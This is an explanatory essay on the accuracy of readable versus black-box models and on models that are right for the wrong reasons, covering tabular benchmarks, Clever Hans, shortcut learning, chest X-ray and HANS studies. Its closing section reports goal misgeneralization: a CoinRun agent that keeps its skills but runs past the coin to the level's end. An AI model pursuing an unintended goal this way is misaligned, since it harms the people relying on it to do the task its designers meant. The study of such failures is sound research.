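| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular, pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% | 83 |
| TabPFN-3, pretrained network | 1,626 | 11.7% | 90 |
| RealMLP, ordinary neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% | 93 |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% | 96 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 100 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% | 110 |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 120 |

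The table uses the tuned and ensembled versions of RealMLP, LightGBM, the EBM and the linear model. Elo alone is not enough to compare models, as the bottom two rows show. The linear model and the random forest have almost the same rating, so each should beat the other about equally often, but the linear model's error is further from the best. It does very well on some datasets and very badly on others.

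Excluding the pretrained networks for now, the gap is small for EBMs and considerable for linear models. With tuning and ensembling, LightGBM leads the EBM by 156 rating points and should beat it on about 71% of datasets, but its error is only about 4% lower. With default settings, the EBM is slightly ahead, at 1,192 to 1,184. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM's rating but only 63 to the EBM's.

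The ensembled EBM may also be harder to read than a single one. In regression, a user can merge the curves because a weighted average of additive models is also additive. But if a classification ensemble averages probabilities, the result no longer splits exactly into curves. An analyst who wants one set of graphs may prefer the EBM that is tuned but not ensembled, which scores 1,220. Even that version averages eight copies trained on different parts of the data.

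The measured gaps are larger for regression than for classification. On the 38 classification datasets, by the same conversion, LightGBM has about 3% less error than the EBM and the linear model about 15% more. On the 13 regression datasets, LightGBM has about 7% less and the linear model 36% more. Billa and colleagues also found that the choice among readable methods mattered much more for regression. With only 13 datasets, the regression figures are uncertain, and the lower margin on the EBM's regression rating is 190 points.

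### Pretrained models

Pretrained tabular models, a new kind of model, hold the top places in the TabArena ranking. Developers train such a model once, on a very large number of tables, most of them artificial. The user then gives it the rows of their own table with known outcomes, along with the new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. When TabArena opened in 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that these models led on small datasets, but many could not handle larger ones. By October 2026, LightGBM had fallen to 25th place, and nearly all the entries above it were pretrained models. The best EBM was 58th and the best linear model 94th.

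These models have widened the gap. Before they arrived, the strongest alternative to the EBM in the table was RealMLP, and a user who switched to it could expect about 7% less error. Switching to Kumo-Tabular should reduce error by about 17%, and it should beat the EBM on 98% of datasets. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.850, the conversion implies about 0.855 for LightGBM and 0.876 for Kumo-Tabular. A hospital might reasonably disregard a gain of 0.005, but would find it harder to dismiss one of 0.026.

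These percentages can mislead on easy tasks, because raising an AUC from 0.998 to 0.999 halves the error. Datasets on which every model does well may account for much of the averages.

The new models are also hard to interpret. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network with 53 million parameters in its classification version, and it gives users no formula or curves for their own data. Its last step resembles a method people can follow, because it averages the known outcomes of the training rows and gives more weight to rows that it represents as similar to the new one. A user who read off those weights would learn which past cases counted most, but not why the network treated them as similar. Rudin's bird-matching networks have the same limitation.

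Most claims about these models come from their developers. Prior Labs, which sells licences for TabPFN, wrote in May 2026 that a single pass of TabPFN-3 outperformed every other model on TabArena. Xiaomi (2026) reported in September that its own model ranked fourth overall. Both claims may have been accurate for the rivals each company included at the time, but in the October table the two models are 12th and 13th. That table also comes from a developer's report, by Cheng and colleagues, who built the model in 11th place. Some of TabArena's organisers also helped to create models on the leaderboard, which they disclose.

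I would put little weight on the order of the leading models or the exact size of their lead. The finding that pretrained models as a group beat boosted trees on this benchmark seems more reliable, because about twenty entries from competing teams support it. The figures for EBMs and linear models also look fairly reliable, since none of these developers was promoting either type of model.

### What the benchmark leaves out

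TabArena's datasets all suit a random split, so the test rows come from the same source as the training rows. Erickson and colleagues excluded tasks where the data change over time. This is a sensible way to get a clean comparison, but it removes the drift that Hand thought would outweigh small gains.

Linear models trail by less on a second benchmark, BeyondArena, whose results Cheng and colleagues also reproduce. Some of its 142 datasets test models on later periods or on groups missing from the training data, so the results hint at how drift affects the gap. By the same rough conversion, LightGBM has 14% less error than the linear model on BeyondArena, compared with 20% on TabArena, and Kumo-Tabular has 23% less, compared with 31%. The smaller gap fits Hand's argument, but the two benchmarks also differ in the size and type of their datasets, so drift may not be the reason. The published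 table has no row for EBMs.

TabArena also uses each dataset unchanged. Its organisers note that modifying the inputs could improve the predictions and change the ranking, so the leaderboard cannot test Rudin's claim that readable models improve results by helping analysts fix their data.

### What makes the gap grow or shrink

Noise shrinks the gap as a proportion of total error because it adds to every model's error. Suppose one model typically misses the predictable part of a house price by $4,000 and a better model misses it by $2,000. With no noise, the better model has half the error. If unpredictable events also move prices by a typical $10,000, the two errors become √(4² + 10²) = 10.8 and √(2² + 10²) = 10.2 thousand dollars, a difference of about 5%. Goethals and colleagues found that noise helped to explain how much accuracy comprehensible models lost across their 90 datasets. If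 Semenova and colleagues are right, simple, accurate models are also most likely to exist for noisy datasets.

Pretrained models may be particularly weak on noisy data. The TabAbax and Xiaomi teams both discard artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict from the inputs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that many real datasets resemble the ones they discard, and that their model may do worse on such data. If so, the 17% lead may overstate the advantage of such a model for predicting re-arrest or loan default. None of the studies described here tested this directly.

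The effect of sample size has become harder to predict. Complicated models should still gain more from extra data than simple ones. Billa and colleagues saw something like this among the readable models. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets, but less well relative to the others as the datasets grew. Its formulas stayed short however much data it had, and extra training time did not help, so the researchers attribute the relative decline to the method's penalty for long formulas.

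However, simple models have an advantage on small datasets only over flexible models trained from scratch. Pretrained models have already learned patterns from other tables, and they first outperformed other models on small datasets. An analyst with 800 rows can no longer assume that a readable model will be as accurate as a flexible one.

Interactions among the inputs also widen the gap, though often by less than one might expect. Suppose a carrier charges for parcels by volume, and the inputs are each parcel's length, width and height. The three measurements are unrelated, and each is spread evenly between zero and one metre. A linear model accounts for 73% of the variation in price, and giving each input its own curve does not help. Adding a term for each pair of inputs raises the figure to 97%. Only the last 3% requires a model that handles all three inputs at once. This may partly explain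 why EBMs, which allow pairs, come much closer to boosted trees than linear models do.

If someone adds a column for the parcel's volume, a straight line fitted to that column alone predicts the price exactly, so the simplest model in the comparison has no accuracy gap. How much accuracy a readable model loses therefore depends on whether anyone has supplied the right inputs.

### Images

A concept bottleneck model is designed to extract meaningful inputs from a picture automatically. The first part scores the picture for a list of named concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "striped wing", and people can read and correct these scores. The second part predicts the class from a weighted sum of the scores.

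In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) compared such models with ordinary networks. They used a language model to list concepts for each class, and a model that matches pictures with text to train the network to score those concepts. Each concept model started from the same trained network as the ordinary model it was compared with, so the difference in accuracy comes mostly from making predictions through the concepts.

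| Task | Ordinary network | Concept model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 76.1% | 72.0% |
| CUB, 200 species of bird | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Places365, 365 kinds of scene | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 70.1% | 65.1% |

The concept models were two to five percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the ordinary network made about 15% fewer mistakes, close to the best pretrained model's advantage over an EBM on tabular data. But that network was an old design, and by 2022 larger networks trained on far more data had passed 90% accuracy on ImageNet. The gap between this concept model and the most accurate network available is therefore much more than four points.

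The concept model also offers less transparency than an EBM does in return for the lost accuracy. A reader can see that "hooked beak" raised the score for a hawk, but the step from pixels to "hooked beak" is still a black box. The network may have learned to score that concept highly because of something else that hawk photographs share, such as open sky.

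## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons

A network that detects hooked beaks by the open sky behind them would classify most hawk photographs correctly, but for the wrong reason. The best-known case of this fault is Clever Hans, a horse owned by a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin named von Osten. In 1904 Hans appeared to add, read and name the days of the week, giving most of his answers by tapping a hoof.

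### Clever Hans

Thousands of people, including professional horse trainers, watched the horse Clever Hans, and none could find a signal. Strangers also got correct answers from him while his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, which made fraud unlikely. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, among them a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for tricks and found none.

Pfungst, one of Stumpf's co-workers, then varied what the questioner knew. In *Clever Hans* (1911), he describes showing the horse cards with numerals that no person present could see. For sums, he and von Osten each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total. He repeated the tests with questioners who did know the answer.

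| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when the questioner did not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Hans also needed to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he was right in 6% of the 35 trials where the questioner stayed out of sight and 89% of the 56 where he could see the questioner. Pfungst eventually noticed that after asking a question, people unknowingly bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the bend and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 + 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

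Earlier observers had changed the questions and the questioner, but Hans, the horse, had always been able to see someone who knew the answer. Another thousand trials of that kind would have looked like more evidence that he could do arithmetic. A test exposes this sort of fault only if it breaks the link between the cue and the right answer, and testers can easily think they have broken it when they haven't. Von Osten's first blinders were so small that Hans could sometimes see past them. In the trials where Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen past them, Hans was right 72% of the time, and von Osten counted these as trials without sight. In a test of calendar dates, Hans got four of 14 right, and his keeper, who was standing there, turned out to have known those four.

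### Shortcuts and other faults

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Researchers also use "shortcut" for the cue that such a rule relies on.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by location. At least three rules fitted the original pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures from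 the same source could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

A model that relies on a shortcut passes the held-out test because the shortcut is also present in the held-out cases. This differs from overfitting, such as memorising the training records, which the test is designed to catch.

Data leakage means that the data contain information the model should not have had. Suppose a lender trains a model to predict default, and one column counts calls from debt collectors. The calls come after missed payments, so the column predicts default almost perfectly, but new applicants have no calls to count. Like a shortcut, a leaked column works in the test and fails in use, but the lender can find it by checking when each column was filled in, without collecting new cases. Hans's questioners, by contrast, gave their cue while he was answering. Leakage can also occur when records of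 the same person end up in both the training and the test data, which makes the test score unreliable whatever the model has learned.

A lucky guess gives no reason to expect another right answer. Pfungst attributed the three correct sums in the table to chance. Someone who tosses a coin to answer 20 yes-or-no questions has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, and the same chance on the next 20. A rule that relies on a shortcut will keep getting similar scores as long as the conditions stay the same. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a right answer, as sometimes happens in the written working of language models.

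Unfair bias and shortcuts overlap, but each can occur without the other. Geirhos and colleagues say that some problems of unfairness involve shortcuts and others do not, and some shortcuts, such as a rule that finds stars by their location, harm nobody. They discuss a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past hiring decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer sex from details such as the name of a women's college. If the same managers go on hiring in the same way, a model like this will keep predicting their decisions accurately, so it will keep passing accuracy tests however unfair it is.

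### When the most accurate rule is the wrong one

A model can end up with a shortcut even when its training goes perfectly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model has to predict yes or no, both answers are equally common, and it has two cues. In training, the genuine cue agrees with the right answer 85% of the time and the shortcut 95% of the time. Given the right answer, the two cues err independently. In use, the shortcut's agreement falls to 50%, so it no longer carries any information about the answer.

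| Case | Share of test cases | Share of cases in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cues right | 80.75% | 42.5% |
| Only the shortcut right | 14.25% | 7.5% |
| Only the genuine cue right | 4.25% | 42.5% |
| Both cues wrong | 0.75% | 7.5% |

When the cues agree, any sensible rule follows them. They disagree in 18.5% of test cases, and the shortcut is right in 77% of those, or 14.25% of all test cases. The most accurate rule therefore sides with the shortcut whenever they disagree, and so ignores the genuine cue. It scores 95% in the test and 50% in use, while a rule that used only the genuine cue would score 85% in both. An analyst who picks the model with the best test score will pick the one that relies on the shortcut.

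The test data contain evidence that the most accurate rule relies on the shortcut, because the rule is wrong in all of the 5% of cases where the shortcut misleads. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero. But an analyst can compute worst-group accuracy only after somebody has thought of the shortcut and labelled the cases by it.

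A model that reports probabilities would also be overconfident in use. In the test, it would correctly give the shortcut's answer a 77% chance whenever the cues disagreed. In use, it would still report 77% in such cases, but the shortcut's answer would be right only 15% of the time.

The shortcut has to become much less reliable before the genuine cue is the better choice. If its agreement fell only to 90%, the shortcut rule would still be five points more accurate. If the shortcut became useless at one site in five and stayed at 95% elsewhere, the rule would average 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. That is still slightly better than the genuine cue, although people at the fifth site would get predictions no better than chance.

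Better genuine information can improve accuracy in use much more than it improves the test score. Suppose there is a second genuine cue that is also right 85% of the time and errs independently of the others. In log odds, the shortcut is worth ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 points and each genuine cue ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, so the two genuine cues outweigh the shortcut when they agree. The best rule's score rises by only 1.5 points in the test, to 96.5%, but by 35 points in use, to 85%.

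### Equal scores, different models

In the original two-cue case, two analysts who trained the same kind of model on the same data would get models with the same defect. But suppose the genuine cue is also right 95% of the time. A rule that follows the genuine cue and a rule that follows the shortcut then both score 95% in the test, so the test cannot separate them. In use, the rule that follows the genuine cue still scores 95%, while the one that follows the shortcut scores 50%.

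*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. The procedure then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, even if another has learned what the user wanted.

An epidemic gives a simple example. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate that difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the early data, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. At the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and 4.5% under the second. In their own simulations,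 D'Amour and colleagues found peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Both parameters are easy to interpret, but choosing between the pairs takes evidence beyond the early case counts, such as how long the illness lasts in patients.

The researchers then looked for the same problem in working systems. They trained one kind of image network 50 times on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The runs averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures. But the average fell by 56 points and the runs differed by only a few, so most of the drop was common to all the runs and underspecification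 explains only a small part of it.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and every version scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the versions on sentences where the wording settles the answer, but a model could instead rely on whether men or women usually do the job mentioned. For each version, they compared how strongly it linked each job with women to the real share of women in that job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across versions, and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a sentence-similarity task. How heavily a version relied on the stereotype depended partly on its random seed and was only weakly related to its test score.

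Readable models can also be right for the wrong reasons. Geneticists often predict a trait with a weighted sum of genetic variants, and many variants are so closely correlated that it hardly matters which of them goes into the sum. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in a large medical database. Their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and was only weakly correlated with their performance on the British group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

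This is the Rashomon effect again, where many models are equally accurate. Rudin sees this as good news because one of them may be readable. But if people choose among them by test score alone, their choice is left to chance.

The two kinds of failure also differ in whether avoiding them lowers test accuracy. Where models tie, choosing the one that relies on the genuine cue leaves test accuracy unchanged, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that building in the right constraints need not lower the score. In the original two-cue case, the better model scores ten points lower in the test but 35 points higher in use. An analyst who saw only the test scores would conclude that it was less accurate.

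### What makes a reason wrong

The calculation assumes that one cue is genuine and the other is a shortcut, but it does not define either term. A cue might be a wrong reason because it does not cause the outcome, because its link with the outcome is unstable, or because it does not suit the model's purpose.

Researchers do not agree on what it means to be right for the wrong reasons. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024), Bell and Wang read 287 papers to see why researchers objected to such correlations. In about 44% of the papers, the objection was that the correlation would not hold on new data; in 36%, that it was irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it was harmful; and in 18%, that a person would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 12 relied on causation, although "spurious" usually has a causal meaning in statistics. The survey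 *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from the statistical meaning, a relationship that is coincidental or due to some outside variable, but its formal definition does not mention causes.

A model can be right for the wrong reasons in the sense that it relies on cues that don't cause the outcome. The argument for judging cues by causation is that mechanisms tend to stay the same when circumstances change. If a model uses all the direct causes of an outcome, and the way they produce it stays the same, its predictions remain valid however much the inputs change. Under these assumptions, it can be proved mathematically that no other model does better in the worst case. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which the correlations among the inputs change. The model with causal constraints had higher error than the unconstrained model on familiar data,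 but lower error after the change. Causes also matter to anyone who plans to act. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night predicts the tides fairly well, since both depend on the moon, but lighting up the night would not raise the tide.

The tides are also an objection, because a brightness reading would keep predicting them for years. Symptoms are a more important objection. A doctor who ignored a fever because it is only an effect of an infection, rather than its cause, would make worse diagnoses.

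In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the causal view on 16 prediction tasks that used tables of data on subjects such as income, diabetes and hospital deaths. They trained models on some groups or places and tested them on others. For each task, they identified the inputs that almost certainly influence the outcome. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were more accurate than models restricted to those causes, on both familiar and new groups. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, improved predictions for new groups. Training methods designed to find causal relationships did no better than ordinary ones.

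In their reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), Machlanski, Riley and colleagues looked at three of the tasks where the causal models had fallen furthest behind. Many of the supposedly causal inputs, such as place of birth in the income data, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between groups, while for many of the other inputs it hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues suspect that some inputs were mislabelled as causal or non-causal, or that unmeasured causes interfered. Nastl and Hardt also say that their results don't contradict the theory, because its assumptions rarely hold in such data. Both sides therefore accept that real tables seldom include all the causes. When some are missing, the guarantee no longer holds, and knowing that an input is a cause is a poor guide to whether it will be reliable elsewhere. This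 evidence comes from tables, where most inputs are causes of the outcome, according to *When Shift Happens* (2025). Photographs may be different because they include skies and other backgrounds that don't cause the outcome.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal model wins:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs, and s is the strength of their link with y, which is 1 in training. The full model, which used all the inputs, did better when s was still 1 in the test, but the model that used only x did better when s flipped to −1. Suppose x and r are unrelated, V is the variance of b·r, and the noise has a variance of 1. With plenty of training data, the expected squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)²V for the full model and 1 + s²V for the model that uses only x, so the full model is better as long as s stays above one half.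 The same errors would result if r were a cause whose effect varied from place to place, so the simulation is an argument about whether an input's link with y is stable, rather than whether it is causal.

Calling a cue spurious when it is **unstable** fits what people usually complain about, and it can be tested by collecting data from somewhere else and seeing if the model still works. But somebody has to specify the conditions under which the cue should hold. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely do, and that no correlation holds under every possible condition, so requiring stability everywhere would make all cues spurious. Hans's cue was very stable in von Osten's courtyard. Pfungst found that it worked at distances of up to three and a half metres and failed completely beyond four and a half.

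Some writers judge a cue by whether it means anything to people. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) describes spurious correlations as features that have no semantic meaning. Its example, which it presents as a legend, is a military model that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned the weather in the photographs. Yet Geirhos and colleagues report that image networks use fine patterns that are almost invisible to people but highly predictive. These patterns hold up on new photographs, so they are not accidents of the training set. In medicine, people may want a model that outperforms doctors, which might require using cues that doctors can't see. However, someone can alter the fine patterns in a picture, and so change the prediction, without visibly changing the picture. This matters a great deal to a company that screens uploads from people who want to evade its filter,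 but hardly at all to a naturalist sorting her own photographs.

**Unsuited to the purpose.** That example suggests judging a cue by the model's purpose, and the asthma rule is the best argument for doing so. If the doctors' explanation is right, the link between asthma and survival was causal, and it was stable enough in the hospital records to pass the test. But it was suitable only for an insurer's forecasts, not for a doctor's decision about whom to send home. Similarly, Hans was bad at arithmetic but noticed small head movements better than any of the spectators did.

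One objection to judging a model's reasons by its purpose is that people can excuse any shortcut by redefining the purpose. The seller of a biased hiring model could say that it was only meant to predict whom the managers would have picked. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Bell and Wang reach a similar view about spuriousness.

I think purpose is still the right standard, provided that people state it before they test the model, along with the conditions of use and the decisions that will follow from the predictions. Whether a cue stays reliable under those conditions is then a factual question. Causal knowledge helps answer it by showing which relationships the decisions will disturb. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, should define the tests, which would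 make it harder for any one party to choose a purpose that suits it. For the pneumonia model, the statement would have included the plan to treat low-risk patients at home. Anyone who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics could have predicted from that plan that the asthma pattern would fail.

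## How models that pass the test fail in use

The pneumonia team set its network aside before any doctor relied on it, so nobody saw it fail. Researchers have since measured how other models with good test scores perform under new conditions. The best-documented cases date from 2018 to 2022, and later systems do better on some of the same tests.

### X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the network on patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on other patients from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

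The two training hospitals had different rates of pneumonia, 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. A model that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. If we pair a random patient who has pneumonia with a random one who doesn't, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH in about 73% of pairs, so the ranking is right. In about 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the ranking is right half the time. In the remaining 2%, it is wrong. That gives 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or roughly 0.86.

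Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the held-out images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

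This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network relied on it. To test that, the researchers built five new datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
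| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, the better the network did in the test and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain by nearly 0.1 in either direction, because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia, but the rise in the test scores is far too large to be chance.

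When Zech and colleagues scored the original network on one training hospital at a time, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its 0.815 in Indiana was therefore about as good as its best result within a single hospital. The 0.931 overstated its skill at reading X-rays, and the fall to 0.815 shouldn't be read as a loss of that skill. A buyer who trusted the 0.931 would still have been badly disappointed. At a setting that caught 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the other X-rays in the combined test. In Indiana, a setting that caught 38 of the 39 cases wrongly flagged 77% of the others.

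When the researchers trained networks on one hospital's data alone, each did worse at the other training hospital, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital. Some of the differences may also come from the labels. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's cases from the radiologists' reports counted a case as positive even when the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

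Using data from only one hospital doesn't remove shortcuts either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

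### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network to see what it had learned. Its 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and its negatives came from the NIH collection of about 112,000 X-rays.

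The network did very well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. If performance is measured as AUC above the chance level of 0.5, a network with a perfect score would drop to 0.75. The researchers then trained a network on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. That network also scored well on its own test data and poorly on the other dataset.

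The researchers checked other explanations for the gap. It was just as large with simpler models. It also remained when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. This check mattered because many Spanish patients might have tested positive but had clear lungs, which would make the task harder for any model.

Software that highlights influential parts of an image pointed to the left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the influence of these cues by editing X-rays. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million and divided the odds for the positive patient by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the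 picture multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits show that the network used the cues, but the figures come from individual images and don't measure how much its overall score depended on them.

The highlighted regions sometimes included the lungs, and the researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for a minority of the models' performance. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, went further than this evidence when it announced the journal version, saying that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators".

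They also found that testing at new hospitals can fail to reveal that a model is right for the wrong reasons. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the beam passed from front to back, at hospitals it has never seen. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a model that relies on sex will pass the new test as well. Zech and colleagues had raised a similar worry about collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a network could do well almost anywhere by detecting the tube. It would then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

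How people assemble the data makes a difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images differed in both sharpness and contrast in a popular COVID-19 X-ray collection that computer scientists had put together. The same check found neither difference in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

A shortcut can also enter before anyone adds labels. Developers often take a model that someone else has trained on a huge number of unlabelled pictures, use it to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and train a small classifier on those numbers. If the numbers record the writing on an X-ray clearly but the state of the lungs poorly, the classifier can do well only by using the writing. Every other classifier built on the same model will start with the same weakness.

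In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann and colleagues showed that this happens. In one case, again involving COVID-19 X-rays, a medical model responded to text on the images. In another, a program that inspected manufactured goods relied on fine pixel noise, and it missed more defects after the software's method of shrinking the images changed. They studied a handful of models, so their work doesn't show how common the problem is. But a fault in a widely shared model could spread to many users who know nothing about its training data.

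### Sentence inference

In the X-ray studies, models may have scored lower because the new images were harder. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) avoided this problem in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by writing test cases on which a particular shortcut would give the wrong answer.

The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. A standard dataset, MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs, and a model can get many of them right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. The researchers counted 2,158 pairs that fit this rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 contain a negation such as "not", so a model could treat those as a special case and keep the rule for everything else.

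McCoy and colleagues wrote 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS, to test this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules are right on half of the pairs and wrong on the other half. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on it. On the HANS pairs where the rules are right, BERT scored at least 95%. The table gives its scores on the pairs where the rules are wrong, with invented examples. It also gives the scores of a 2023 version of GPT-4, taken from *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023).

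| What the rule takes to be implied | Example where it fails | BERT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any sentence made of the same words | "The cook was thanked by the guest", so the cook thanked the guest | 16% | 92–94% |
| Any unbroken run of the words | "The pilot near the nurse laughed", so the nurse laughed | 4% | 46–48% |
| Any complete clause | "If the singer left, the crowd cheered", so the singer left | 16% | 35–49% |

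Guessing would score 50%, so BERT's errors were systematic. Three linguists averaged 97%, so people can judge these sentences correctly. Paid online workers averaged only 76%, but they made about as many mistakes when the rules gave the right answer as when the rules gave the wrong one, which suggests that the workers weren't following them.

BERT also seems to have been capable of the task. Other research had found that it could distinguish a sentence's subject from its object. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored 100% on HANS and about the same as before on MNLI. The original training data had done little to make BERT use information it could already represent.

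MNLI scores gave almost no indication of how badly a model would do on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On HANS pairs that swap the subject and the object, the copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2%.

GPT-4 had largely overcome the first shortcut by 2023, but it still did no better than guessing on the other two. Several generations of language models have followed it, so this is weak evidence about the best current ones. Models built the older way, by fine-tuning for the task, haven't improved. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that ordinary models of this kind predicted "implied" on 94.7% of HANS pairs, though that answer is correct for only half of them. In *UNMASK* (2026), a normally trained BERT scored 52.4% on HANS as a whole, where always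 answering "implied" would have scored 50%.

### The coin at the end of the level

The X-ray and language models gave wrong answers when their cue failed. A program that takes actions can also fail by skilfully carrying out the wrong task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network to play by trial and error, rewarding it only for collecting the coin.

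In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The trained program reached it reliably, even in levels that were not used in training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than the intended goal. They argue that this can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable system can do more harm when pursuing the wrong goal.

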